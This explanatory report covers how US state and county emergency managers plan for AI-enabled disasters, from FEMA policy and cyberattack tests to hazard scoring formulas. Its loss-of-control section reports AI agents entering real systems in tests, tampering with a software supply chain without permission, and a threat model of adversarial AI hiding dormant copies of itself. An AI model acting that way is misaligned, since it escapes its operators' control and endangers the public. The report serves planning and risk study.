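# Planning for AI-enabled disasters in state and local emergency management

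## How state and local governments plan for disasters

Emergency management is the part of government that prepares for disasters, runs the response and organises the recovery. In the United States it belongs mostly to cities, counties and states, which routinely handle floods, storms, fires and chemical spills. An AI-enabled disaster would be a mass-casualty event or infrastructure failure that an AI system causes or helps a person to cause. Officials planning for one start from the plans, assessments, exercises and legal powers they already have for older hazards.

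### Who is responsible

City and county governments respond first. Their firefighters, police, medics and road crews are already there, and a local emergency manager coordinates their work under one plan. In a small county, the manager is often one person who also holds another job. If the county runs out of people or equipment, it asks the state for help. The state's emergency management agency can then bring in state police, public works crews and the National Guard. If the state runs out too, the governor can ask the president for federal help, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinates. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding State Capacity for Emergency Management* (2026) quotes Robert Fenton, who was running FEMA in June 2026, describing the system that month as "locally executed, state-led and federally supported".

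This order exists partly because the people nearest the river know the ground and get there soonest, and partly because of the law. Governors get their emergency powers from state statutes, and counties get all their authority from the state. Counties in Texas, Wyoming and Delaware can use only the powers the state has granted them, while counties in Arkansas, Kansas and Oregon run their local affairs within limits the state sets. A Texas county that wanted its own disaster relief fund might therefore need the legislature to act first, and the Texas legislature holds no regular session in some years.

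State and local governments handle most incidents without federal involvement. The National Emergency Management Association, the professional association of state emergency management directors, counted 28,469 incidents handled by state and local authorities in fiscal year 2025. Over the same period, governors made 439 declarations of emergency or disaster, and the president declared 61 major disasters, or roughly one for every 470 incidents.

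States also help one another. Under the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which all fifty states have joined, a governor who has declared an emergency can request crews and equipment from other states and reimburse them later. The Congressional Research Service reports that 541 of these missions took 15,146 people to 24 states between January 2024 and May 2025. The compact works because a flood in one state usually leaves most others unaffected and able to help. Fewer states would be able to help during a pandemic, or if malicious software hit water utilities across the country in the same week.

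The Stafford Act of 1988 sets the terms on which a president may declare an emergency or a major disaster and release federal aid. The event must be severe enough that an effective response is "beyond the capabilities of the State and the affected local governments". After a declaration, FEMA typically repays at least three-quarters of recovery costs, according to PBS. The Disaster Mitigation Act of 2000 amended the Stafford Act to make advance planning a condition of some of that money. A state without a current mitigation plan can still get emergency aid, but not federal funds for permanent rebuilding.

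### One flood, five instruments

Suppose a county of 60,000 people with a river running through its main town. (The county and its numbers are invented; the procedure is real.)

The first plan is the hazard mitigation plan, which state and local governments write years before a flood to reduce long-term risk. They renew it every five years, with FEMA's approval. The core of the plan is an assessment of which hazards may strike, where, and how often, as FEMA's *The State's Role in Hazard Mitigation Planning* sets out for the states. For the river, the county's planners have decades of gauge readings and a federal floodplain map. They count 900 homes inside the mapped zone and propose buying out the forty lowest houses, raising a road, and enlarging a culvert. Natural hazards are the only ones FEMA requires the assessment to cover, though some governments add others.

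States and large urban areas must complete a Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA) to receive certain federal grants. A single county normally contributes to one of these assessments instead of writing its own. Planners imagine a scenario, such as a river cresting two feet above its record at night in March, and estimate how many people it would drive from their homes. From that estimate they set a capability target, a measurable statement of what the jurisdiction must be able to do, for how many people and how fast. In this example, the target might be to shelter 2,000 people within 24 hours. Planners then compare the target with what they have in a companion document, the stakeholder preparedness review. If the region owns 1,200 cots, it is 800 short. Officials can use that shortfall to argue for grant money, and whoever writes the next plan must account for it.

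The next plan, the emergency operations plan, sets out who does what once a disaster begins. Planners usually write a base plan and attach annexes, each for one function or one hazard. The Mississippi Emergency Management Agency's *State Comprehensive Emergency Management Plan* (2024) has sixteen annexes for functions such as transportation, mass care, and search and rescue. It has eight more for specific incidents, such as hurricanes, dam or levee breaches, infectious disease and cyberattacks. In the invented county, the mass care annex would name the schools that open as shelters, the agency that runs them and the neighbouring jurisdiction that lends the missing cots.

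Officials then test the plan in an exercise. The cheapest kind is the tabletop, in which they talk through their decisions together while a facilitator reads out a worsening scenario. For example, the schools superintendent might point out that the road to the largest shelter would flood before the shelter is due to open. The after-action report would record the problem and who must fix it. The emergency manager would then pick another school as the shelter, and the road would get higher priority in the next mitigation plan.

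When the river rises, the mayor and then the governor declare emergencies. The governor's declaration loosens purchasing rules, frees state money and staff, lets the state use the interstate compact, and puts the state's emergency plan into effect, which is a precondition for federal help. Local, state and FEMA officials then add up the damage, which can take weeks. The governor generally has thirty days from the incident to request federal help. FEMA makes a recommendation, but the president alone decides. Approval can bring money for mitigation as well as repairs, and the county can then apply for the forty buyouts in its mitigation plan.

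In practice, governments link these steps more loosely. *Improving Assessments in Emergency Management* (Barnosky, Lauland and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study for FEMA, compared actual plans and drew on input from 259 officials and experts. In ten of the fifteen states reviewed, the THIRA and the mitigation plan shared at least half their hazards. But the two processes run on different calendars and use the same terms in different ways, and the capability gaps that states identified had little relation to those their own big cities identified. A survey of participants suggested that THIRAs are widely used in planning and exercises, but in interviews, state and local officials often said they used them only to get the grants. Governments plan for flooding better than for most hazards. Every jurisdiction in the sample listed it and devoted a good share of its mitigation work to it.

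### The all-hazards idea

Mississippi's emergency plan has no incident annex for an ordinary river flood because other parts of the plan already cover the shelter, transport, rescue and public information that a flood calls for. This is called all-hazards planning, which means preparing common functions that serve in any disaster. It assumes that disasters with different causes have the same consequences. Families who flee a flood, a wildfire or a leaking rail car, for example, all need somewhere to sleep.

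The idea grew out of civil defence. During the early Cold War, the nuclear threat led the federal government to take on a standing role in local preparedness, and it helped pay for sirens, shelters and local directors. By the 1970s local directors were using civil defence staff and equipment for natural disasters such as floods and tornadoes, while federal disaster programmes were spread across several agencies. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter founded FEMA, which combined many of these programmes, including civil defence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Disaster Policy Nerds Explain the Good, Bad, and Ugly* describes disaster response before then as "largely disorganized and reactive". After the attacks of September 11, 2001, FEMA became part of the new Department of Homeland Security.

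The assumption works well for shelter and food, but less well when somebody has to find the cause and stop it. Flood water goes down by itself, whereas a virus may keep spreading, or an intruder may remain in a computer network, until specialists intervene. Those specialists mostly work outside emergency management, which is a good reason to have separate annexes for infectious disease and cyberattacks.

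Planners call a hazard novel when they have little or no local history from which to estimate its frequency or damage. They usually also lack a map of who is exposed and a settled lead agency. For river flooding, planners have a long gauge record, a floodplain map that shows which streets would flood, and a forecast that everybody knows the National Weather Service issues. For an AI system that has escaped its operators' control, a county planner has no return period, no map of who is exposed, and no obvious agency to call.

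Neither the THIRA nor the mitigation plan's risk assessment makes up for this. Barnosky and colleagues concluded that neither was designed to anticipate events unlike those of the past, and fewer than half of the mitigation assessments they reviewed dealt with future or emerging threats. Barnosky and colleagues were thinking mostly of climate change, but planners will presumably struggle more with a hazard that has no historical record than with a flood somewhat larger than any on record.

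### Responsibility moves towards the states

Since March 2025, federal policy has pushed against both the old division of labour and the all-hazards approach. President Trump's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) states that preparedness is best "owned and managed at the State, local, and even individual levels". It also ordered a review of federal preparedness policies to "move away from an all-hazards approach". A national strategy was due within 90 days but did not appear until June 2026. The White House's *2026 National Resilience Strategy* (2026) states that the all-hazards approach "has reached the limit of its utility". It calls for measuring risk by realistic assessments rather than "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios", with the help of a National Risk Register that quantifies dangers to infrastructure.

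Ranking hazards by measured risk makes it harder to plan for novel ones, because it favours hazards that have already happened often enough to measure. All-hazards planning lets a county partly prepare for hazards it cannot foresee. An official who proposes an AI scenario may well be told that it is speculative. She could answer that the executive order lists cyberattacks among the risks that matter and that the register is meant to cover "malign" risks as well as natural ones. Much depends on what federal officials put in the register. The order binds federal agencies but not the states, so a state can keep its all-hazards plan.

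FEMA has survived. Hersher (2026) reported in *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA* that David Richardson, who tried to eliminate the agency while he led it in 2025, now says the administration has given up on that goal. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed Cameron Hamilton as administrator, who had lost the acting post in May 2025 after saying that FEMA should not be abolished. He took over a weakened agency. Frank (2026) reported in *GAO* in August that Congress's auditors had found staffing critically low and the agency at risk of failure.

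Hamilton has kept to the policy of moving work to the states. On October 20, 2026, he told state emergency directors that they must build up the money and skills to handle most disasters without federal help. He added that changes could begin "in the next six months", according to a Politico report cited in *FEMA chief tells states to prepare to go it alone on disasters* (Miller, 2026). The administration had made no formal announcement by then and was still approving aid for weather disasters. Days before he spoke, FEMA had released a report that described state disaster agencies as "typically understaffed and underfunded" (Williams, 2026, *FEMA Chief Tells States*). In the opinion piece *Last Chance* (2026), Richardson argues that the plan will fail because states have grown too dependent on federal money.

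In May 2026 a review council appointed by Trump recommended raising the damage thresholds for federal aid and replacing project-by-project repayment with lump sums. The Congressional Research Service judged that the administration could change the criteria for declarations by itself but would probably need legislation to restructure the grants. By August lawmakers had taken no significant action on the proposals, States Newsroom reported. According to the National Association of Counties' *FEMA review council releases final report recommending sweeping changes*, the council's plan would get money to states within 30 days of a presidential declaration, based on criteria such as wind speed or flood depth. This matters for novel hazards because there is no agreed equivalent for a cyberattack, let alone for an incident involving an AI system.

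For now, states have to guess whether and when federal disaster aid will come. *Trump is taking longer to approve disaster aid* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that approvals routinely take weeks or months. A Politico analysis in March found that Trump had approved 89% of requests from Republican-led states and 23% from Democratic-led ones. Craig Fugate, who ran FEMA under President Obama, doubts that partisanship explains the whole gap. Many of the refusals concerned snow, which the administration does not want to pay for, and Fugate told States Newsroom (*FEMA is off the chopping block*, 2026) that he had not seen it refuse aid for a catastrophe. If he is right, a state could still expect help after an AI-enabled attack that killed many people, but help after a small attack would be much less certain. Some states have begun to set money aside. Tennessee's governor asked for $100 million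 for a fund to cover disasters that do not qualify for federal aid, and lawmakers approved $44.2 million.

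## The AI scenarios planners are asked to consider

Most warnings about AI disasters come from AI researchers and security agencies, who describe what a model can do. An emergency manager needs to know which services would stop, for how many people and for how long. Four families of scenario cover most of what planners hear about:

- a cyberattack, carried out with AI, on power, water, hospitals or emergency calls;
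- a biological, chemical or explosive attack that somebody prepares with AI's help;
- loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot readily stop it;
- a widespread outage with no attacker, which might start with an emergency software repair or the failure of an AI system that other services depend on.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) splits each risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For a biological weapon, the hazard is a model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of the agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Counties can do very little about the hazard, so their work starts with the event. Their work also starts at a much smaller scale than researchers usually have in mind. Chin reserves "catastrophic" for harm such as several million deaths,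 but a week without running water would be a disaster for a county of 60,000.

### Cyberattacks on essential services

The best evidence on hacking comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests the most capable AI models. With the security firm SpecterOps, it spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's earlier test networks contained a weak path for models to find, but *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as having "no intentionally planted route to compromise". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

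OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all twelve of its runs in November. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and that one took little more than five hours and cost about $50. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, also succeeded in every run that finished, but needed nearly three times as long. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. These prices matter to small places because a criminal who has to pay skilled hackers for weeks of work will probably pick a large company or a big city, but may think a rural water district is worth trying at $168 an attempt.

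The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Nobody was defending the network, a limitation AISI has also noted in its earlier simulations, where models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The lack of defenders is less of an objection for a county than for a bank, since many small utilities presumably have nobody watching their networks at night.

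A company network also differs from the control systems that run pumps and turbines, which AISI simulates separately in a test called Cooling Tower. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Results on real software and hardware are more mixed than on simulated networks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that in one such test the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top category.

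Actual attacks were slower to increase. Martin reported on September 22, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, with no comparable rise in attacks. By November 24 the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers were combining cheap AI models with legitimate security-testing software. They exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their attacks were noisy enough to detect easily. The agency thought standard precautions could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

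The NCSC argues in its annual report that defenders keep a structural advantage because they own their systems and can change them, but only if they invest in using it. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the agency, expects attackers to gain more in the short term. His view better fits a county whose only IT technician is months behind on repairs. The agency also thinks it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028 (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

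Developers can withhold a dangerous model or add safeguards, but anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In AISI's tests, open-weight models trailed the best models by six to ten months in 2025, and the gap later narrowed. If the lag stays similar, a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra could be free to download in 2027. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

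In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had already told the federal government, and they do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. They have not named the algorithms or published their methods. The newer federal standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses, and both companies plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. For a county, the most likely early effect is a large job replacing the affected cryptography. Remote pump controls, alerting systems and staff logins may need vendor updates, and some could go out of service during the change.

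### Biological, chemical and explosive attacks

Four widely used chatbots produced information that could help someone plan a feasible attack, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026 by GAO, Congress's auditing agency. An attacker would still have to obtain the materials, do the work competently and avoid the police, and would-be attackers have failed at each of those steps before.

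The evidence on biology is less direct than the evidence on hacking. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than thirty frontier systems, including their abilities in chemistry and biology. Testers can have a model attack a simulated network, but they cannot responsibly run the same test with a dangerous pathogen. They have to infer the danger from how well the model answers expert questions or helps with harmless laboratory work.

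Developers have acted on that uncertainty. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In September 2025 Chin knew of no credible claim that a model had suggested a previously unknown route to a biological weapon. Models have improved a great deal since then, so neither judgement shows how large the risk is now.

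For local planners, AI probably changes the likelihood of these attacks more than their consequences. A hospital treating blast injuries needs the same surgeons and blood whether or not the bomber used a chatbot. An unfamiliar pathogen would be an exception, because existing tests and drugs might not work on it.

### Loss of control

So far the evidence for loss of control comes from tests. Martin reported that during security tests in the summer of 2026, models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into real computer systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. Models that gain access this way are still far from being unstoppable. AISI published an incident report about an AI agent's unsanctioned behaviour during one of AISI's routine tests. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra tampered with the software supply chain without permission in simulations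 more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) deals with the worse case, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". The paper separates accidents from adversarial incidents. In an accident, many AI systems might compete for electricity or money faster than people can intervene, and the trouble stops once somebody disconnects them from each other. Automatic cut-offs, like the trading halts stock exchanges use in a crash, suit that case. An adversarial system works against the people trying to stop it. It might leave dormant copies of itself on other machines, which officials would have to find before they could safely reconnect a network.

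Containing a loss of control over AI could itself cause a disaster. Gruetzemacher's measures escalate from closer monitoring and isolating particular machines to shutting down networks and computing centres and, at the extreme, cutting off power and industrial production. A county might therefore experience a loss of control mainly as a power cut ordered by national authorities. Its staff would have to keep home oxygen and dialysis patients alive without knowing when the power would return, and restoring service quickly, as they usually try to do, could undo the containment.

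This is one researcher's proposal, and it leaves out detection and verification. Both matter a lot to local officials, because someone would have to tell a county that the power cut was deliberate, and why.

### Outages without an attacker

A run of technical failures in November 2026 exposed state and local governments to a mild version of this scenario. On Thursday, November 12, people around the world began losing access to Microsoft's email, calendars and Teams, its messaging and meeting service. Some had problems for more than 24 hours, and Microsoft had fully restored service by Saturday. The company traced the failure to server problems linked to a network capacity upgrade and a later network change, according to *Grounded planes, dead email, lost satellites* (Frank, 2026).

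On Friday a fault in the disaster-recovery systems of Workday, which makes payroll and timekeeping software, cut off many employers until the following day. A separate failure at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded planes across the United States, and airlines cancelled more than 10,000 flights that week. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and United Airlines also had outages.

The Microsoft outage stalled work and communications in courts and governments worldwide, including Congress (Lotz, *How the Microsoft outage impacted courts and governments*, 2026). Hospitals and universities also had trouble (ABC News, *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities*, 2026). In southeast Michigan, the disruption to government agencies and schools continued into a second day (CBS News, *Detroit, Michigan government offices among those affected by Microsoft outage*, 2026).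 Around Phoenix, local departments lost email and other communications, but first responders kept responding to emergency calls (Caffrey, *Microsoft outage disrupts Valley agencies, but emergency services continue*, 2026).

Phoenix's dispatch presumably kept working because it did not depend on the services that failed. A county that had moved its call-taking to the same provider might have done worse. In *AI is supercharging vulnerability discovery* (Quinlan, 2026), Randy Rose of the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that advises state and local governments, said some governments lost Teams and their shared files along with their email. An office that planned to switch to Teams when email failed, and kept its emergency contact list in a shared folder, would have lost email, Teams and the list. Rose urged governments to plan a backup means of communication.

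Investigators found no sign of an attack, and the explanations involved ordinary IT administration. AI is more relevant to future outages because it is speeding up the discovery of software flaws. Rose counted about 4,274 newly disclosed flaws in October 2025 and 17,060 in October 2026. He estimated that about 90% of disclosed flaws are not practically exploitable, but governments still have to track, test and install the fixes. Martin reported that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month.

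Any fix for a security flaw can break something else. An administrator who hears that attackers are already using a flaw may install the fix without testing it, and thousands of others may do the same that night. Rose's colleagues advised governments to treat outages as a "new normal".

Failures of AI systems can also lead to the same result. Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, had problems in November along with email, which was probably a minor nuisance for most offices. A failure would matter more if dispatch centres in several states relied on one company's model to translate emergency calls, because a fault at that company would leave them all looking for interpreters at once.

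### What a county would face

The table restates these scenarios in an emergency manager's terms for the invented county of 60,000 people. The duration in the last row comes from the November outages. The other entries are rough planning assumptions, which a real county would replace with its own.

| Scenario | Services lost | People affected | Warning time | Duration | Places hit at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
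| Cyberattack | Power, water, hospital records or emergency call-taking | All users of the service, up to 60,000 | None to a few days | Days to weeks | One utility, or many that use the same software |
| Biological attack | Hospital beds, health staff, schools | A few at first, possibly most of the county | None before release; cases appear later | Weeks to many months | One at first, then many if it spreads |
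| Chemical or explosive attack | Nearby roads and buildings, emergency room capacity | Dozens to thousands | Usually none | Hours to days, longer for repairs | Usually one |
| Loss of control | Any networked service, plus power or internet that authorities shut off | Unknown, possibly everyone | Unknown, possibly none | Hours if a cut-off works, otherwise unknown | Possibly the whole country |
| Outage without an attacker | Email, file sharing, payroll, flights | Most government staff, and residents indirectly | None, or days for planned repairs | Hours to about two days | Potentially every customer of the vendor |

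Most of the losses in the table are familiar. Counties already plan to open shelters during a power cut, hand out bottled water and sort casualties after an explosion. Emergency managers can use these plans without deciding whether AI was involved.

Existing plans work less well when a disaster starts in many places at once, an adversary adapts, the cause is in doubt, and communications can't be trusted. None of these problems is entirely new. Pandemics strike nearly everywhere, for example, and terrorists change their methods. But an AI-enabled disaster could bring all four problems in the same week.

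A disaster that starts in many places at once undermines mutual aid between counties as well as between states. If the same malicious software shuts down water systems in the invented county and its neighbour, the neighbour will need the cots it had promised to lend. Specialists would run out sooner than supplies, because a state may own plenty of generators but have very few people who can rebuild an infected control system, and every affected utility would be calling the same few firms.

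An attacker, unlike a flood, can watch a county restore its water controls and break in again through another account. Martin reported that the AI hacking tools described by the NCSC search exhaustively, learn from their failures immediately and cost little to keep running. Recovery planners usually assume that a repaired service will stay repaired. For this kind of attack, a county would need to be able to run its pumps by hand for longer than the first repair takes.

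The November outages raised doubts about their cause even though nobody was attacking. PBS News' *Could everything be broken?* (2026) set them beside other events from that Friday, including a ship collision in New Orleans, drones over an American air base in Britain and a bomb near an ethanol plant in Ohio. Officials found no evidence of a link between the Microsoft and FAA failures, but a county manager could not have known that on the first morning. A faulty update, a criminal attack and a runaway AI system might all look the same at first, with blank screens, but they require different responses. After a faulty update, technicians want to reverse the change and reconnect quickly, whereas after a break-in they need to keep machines disconnected and preserve the evidence.

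Criminals exploited the confusion by setting up websites that delivered malicious software and had addresses a letter or two different from real ones, Rose told Quinlan. False stories also spread about a global blackout on November 17, the date of a FEMA emergency test. In a deliberate attack, someone could also clone the sheriff's voice and use it to order an evacuation. Officials who have lost email would need another way to check who is speaking, such as calling back a number they already have on paper.

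## Hazard mitigation plans: how a hazard is listed, scored and acted on

A county's main way to limit the damage from these scenarios years in advance is its hazard mitigation plan, in which officials rank the hazards the county faces and attach projects to them. A hazard missing from the plan or ranked near the bottom is unlikely to get a project.

### From a list of hazards to an approved plan

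The federal regulations for state plans (44 CFR 201.4) and local plans (44 CFR 201.6) both require planners to cover every natural hazard that can affect the area. FEMA's *State Mitigation Planning Policy Guide* (2025), the agency's official interpretation of the state rules, defines natural hazards as those created by "meteorological, environmental, or geological events". A state must give a risk-based reason for omitting a commonly recognised natural hazard, but needs no reason to omit cyberattacks, terrorism or AI.

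Planners write a profile of each hazard they list, covering where it could strike, how severe it could be (its "extent"), when it has struck before, and how likely it is to strike again. A planner in the invented county can fill in all four for the river from the floodplain map and the gauge record. FEMA lets states express probability as a historical frequency, a statistical estimate, a map, or a word such as "likely" if they quantify or define the word in the plan.

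Cyberattacks fit this form badly, as City and County of Honolulu's *Deliberate Hazards* (2025) illustrates. This chapter of the city's mitigation plan gives the location as anywhere in the city, then names the systems most at risk, such as water, power, hospitals and the airport. For extent, it uses a federal scale for cyber incidents that runs from "baseline" to "emergency". For history, it lists five incidents between 2020 and 2024. The only one with a recorded cost was a ransomware attack in June 2024, which shut down the bus operator's websites, vehicle tracking and payment systems and did about $300,000 of damage. Neither the governor nor the mayor proclaimed an emergency over any of the five.

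The planners used this history to calculate a 100% chance of a cyberattack in any given year. They apparently divided the number of incidents by the number of years, although their probability table lists four incidents, which would give 80%. Either figure is reasonable for phishing emails and ransomware at a bus company, but can't be used to estimate how often an attacker will black out Oʻahu.

Planners next estimate what each hazard could damage. States must estimate potential losses to their own buildings and infrastructure in dollars, and identify the jurisdictions most exposed. To estimate flood losses, a planner can lay the floodplain map over the property records. Honolulu's planners found losses from deliberate attacks too hard to quantify and described them in words instead.

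Planners then choose actions and decide who will carry them out. The state reviews each local plan before passing it to FEMA. For state plans, FEMA tries to finish its review within 45 days and gives no conditional approvals, so one missing element can hold up the whole plan. This scrutiny does not extend to the optional hazards, so a government could presumably add a chapter on AI without risking its plan's approval, but FEMA would not check the chapter's quality.

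### How planners score a hazard

Many planners rank their hazards with a points formula called the Calculated Priority Risk Index. In its common form it is:

score = 0.45 × probability + 0.30 × magnitude + 0.15 × warning time + 0.10 × duration

Each factor gets between 1 and 4 points, so the weighted total also falls between 1 and 4. In *Planning Area Hazard Rankings*, which Pottawattamie County, Iowa, based on a 2024 survey, tornadoes got 4 points for probability, 3 for severity, 4 for warning time and 4 for duration. After weighting, the total is 1.80 + 0.90 + 0.60 + 0.40 = 3.70, the highest score of the sixteen hazards. Earthquakes scored lowest, at 1.45.

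*Individual Jurisdiction Hazard Scores*, from Scott County, Iowa, defines the points used to score hazards. Probability runs from "unlikely" to "highly likely", and magnitude from "negligible" to "catastrophic". A hazard with less than six hours' warning gets 4 for warning time, and one that lasts more than a week gets 4 for duration.

The points are largely a matter of opinion, even for a familiar hazard. In Scott County, the town of Maysville rated a tornado as unlikely and scored the hazard at 1.45, while Princeton rated one as highly likely and scored it at 4.00, although the weather can hardly differ that much within one county. Kansas adopted the index for the whole state. The planners of Kansas Region L acknowledged in their regional plan that it was not fully accurate, but valued it as "a platform for discussion".

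Other planners use different weights and factors. Wake County (2020), in North Carolina, gave probability a weight of only 0.30 and added a fifth factor for how much of the county a hazard would affect. The Sauk-Suiattle Indian Tribe, in Washington state, also scores the area affected, and the figures in its *2025 Hazards of Concern Ranking Scores* (2025) imply a weight of 0.40 for probability. The City and County of Honolulu's *Hazard Ranking* (2025) uses a formula with separate terms for the city's capacity to adapt and for climate change.

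### Where an AI-enabled grid attack would rank

Suppose someone uses an AI model to break into the control systems of the invented county's electricity supplier. The power goes off without warning one January night and stays off for four days. A planner would probably score this attack 4 for magnitude, 4 for warning time and 3 for duration. These scores contribute 1.20 + 0.60 + 0.30 = 2.10 to the total, and each point of probability adds another 0.45.

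The table shows the result for each possible probability score and where the attack would rank if Pottawattamie County added it to its list. The last column uses Wake County's weights and assumes that the whole county loses power.

| Probability score | Common index | Place in Pottawattamie County's list | Wake County's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unlikely) | 2.55 | 10th of 17, medium priority | 3.00 |
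| 2 (occasional) | 3.00 | 4th, medium priority | 3.30 |
| 3 (likely) | 3.45 | 2nd, high priority | 3.60 |
| 4 (highly likely) | 3.90 | 1st, high priority | 3.90 |

The attack could rank below flash floods or above tornadoes, depending on its probability, which nobody knows. Probability affects the total more than any other factor does. Moving from the lowest score to the highest changes the total by 1.35 for probability, 0.90 for magnitude and 0.30 for duration. Wake County's weights reduce the effect of probability to 0.90, which is still enough to move a hazard a long way up or down a list.

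Giving weight to probability makes sense. If four-day blackouts caused by attackers are far rarer than damaging thunderstorms, the county may be right to deal with thunderstorms first. But a score of 1 can mean either that planners know the hazard is rare or that they don't know how common it is.

Some planning agencies do not distinguish between hazards that are rare and hazards whose frequency is unknown. KIPDA's *Measuring hazards*, which sets out the method of a regional agency in Kentucky, rates a hazard's probability as low if it has never happened but could. CCRPC's *2016 County Risk Estimation Tables* (2016), from a regional planning commission in Vermont, reserve the two lowest of five probability scores for hazards of "unknown" frequency. The commission multiplied each hazard's probability score by its damage score, and six hazards scored between 16 and 28. A hazard as damaging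 as the most damaging of those six, but of unknown and presumably low frequency, would have scored 9.

Honolulu's method would give the same attack the top score for probability if planners counted it as another cyberattack, because cyberattacks happen every year. Kentucky's method would give it the lowest score, as a new hazard with no history. Both methods are ordinary, yet they put the attack in the top and bottom rows of the table.

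A plan could also list the attack under an existing category whose score doesn't fit it. Pottawattamie County gave "infrastructure failure" 4 points for probability and 1 for severity, presumably with everyday breakdowns in mind, so an attack listed there would look frequent and nearly harmless. Planners can avoid most of these problems by scoring routine cyberattacks and a long blackout as separate hazards. A single score would combine the frequency of phishing with the severity of a four-day power cut and fit neither event.

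### Estimating probability without a history

ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* reports that Britain's national risk assessment judged malicious risks by the attackers' intent, their ability to succeed and the vulnerability of their targets, rather than relying on counts of past attacks. Officials averaged all cyberattacks into one risk with a likelihood of 5–25%, which mixes small attacks with large ones much as Honolulu's count does. Local planners can be more specific. Staffordshire Prepared (2026), the emergency planning partnership for an English county, lists cyberattacks on infrastructure as a separate risk and has five likelihood bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%.

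An American county could make a rough judgement of the same kind. AISI's tests are evidence of what an attacker with a good model can do. The electricity company knows, or could find out, which of its controls an intruder could reach from the internet. Intent is harder to judge, because a county emergency manager usually has no intelligence on who might want to attack the local grid. The judgement would still be a guess, but people could dispute the reasons for it, which they can't do when the plan gives only a score of 1 or 4.

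Expert opinion is another option. Wood, Pennaz and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-hazard risk analysis for the U.S. Department of the Interior*, combined experts' descriptions of each hazard with emergency managers' stated priorities and maps of the assets exposed. They concluded that this method was more transparent and flexible than the usual likelihood matrix. The exercise covered 75 natural, technological and adversarial hazards, according to USGS's *Threat prioritization framework and input data for a multi-hazard risk analysis* (2022). A county of 60,000 could not afford an exercise that large, but it could ask a few specialists about one or two hazards.

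None of these methods removes the uncertainty, so publishing a range would be more honest. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) did this for damage in its *California State Hazard Mitigation Plan* (2023). Cal OES had no standard formula for what large urban fires would cost the state in lost building contents, so it calculated the loss at 10%, 30% and 50% damage and got results from about $1.8 billion to $8.8 billion. A county could likewise publish the score of a grid attack at all four levels of probability and start with the measures that are worth their cost even at the lowest.

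### How states treated pandemics

COVID-19 showed what states had done about pandemics, a hazard FEMA did not require them to include in their mitigation plans. Influenza pandemics had killed millions of people over the previous century, so planners had far more history to work with than they have for AI. Three groups of researchers later read the plans.

*Hazardous Conditions*, by the National Center for Disaster Preparedness at Columbia University, set out to review the plans of 50 states and five territories and could classify 52 of them. Fourteen did not mention pandemics or infectious disease. Eight mentioned them without saying how to reduce the risk, twelve discussed the risk in part, eleven had either a fuller assessment or a long-term strategy, and seven had both.

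In *The role of natural hazard mitigation plans in an age of pandemics*, Lawson and Tobey (2022) looked only at the 50 states. They found that 27 had identified pandemics as a hazard and that four had included actions to mitigate them. They judged that none was sufficiently prepared for COVID-19.

*Content analysis of state hazard mitigation plans* (2022) covered 49 states, the District of Columbia and four territories. The researchers searched for the words "pandemic" and "influenza", then checked each plan against nine items. These included public health measures, such as protective equipment, quarantine, hygiene and vaccination, and planning tasks, such as assessing who was most vulnerable or estimating the economic cost. Thirteen plans did not acknowledge any need to address pandemics, and another thirteen only acknowledged it. Only the California and Illinois plans had all nine items.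 Seven plans covered protective equipment and four covered hygiene.

| Review | Plans classified | Broadest count | Strictest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Center for Disaster Preparedness | 52 | 38 mention pandemics | 7 have a thorough assessment and a strategy |
| Lawson and Tobey | 50 | 27 identify pandemics as a hazard | 4 include mitigation actions |
| *Content analysis of state hazard mitigation plans* | 54 | 41 acknowledge a need to address pandemics | 2 have all nine items |

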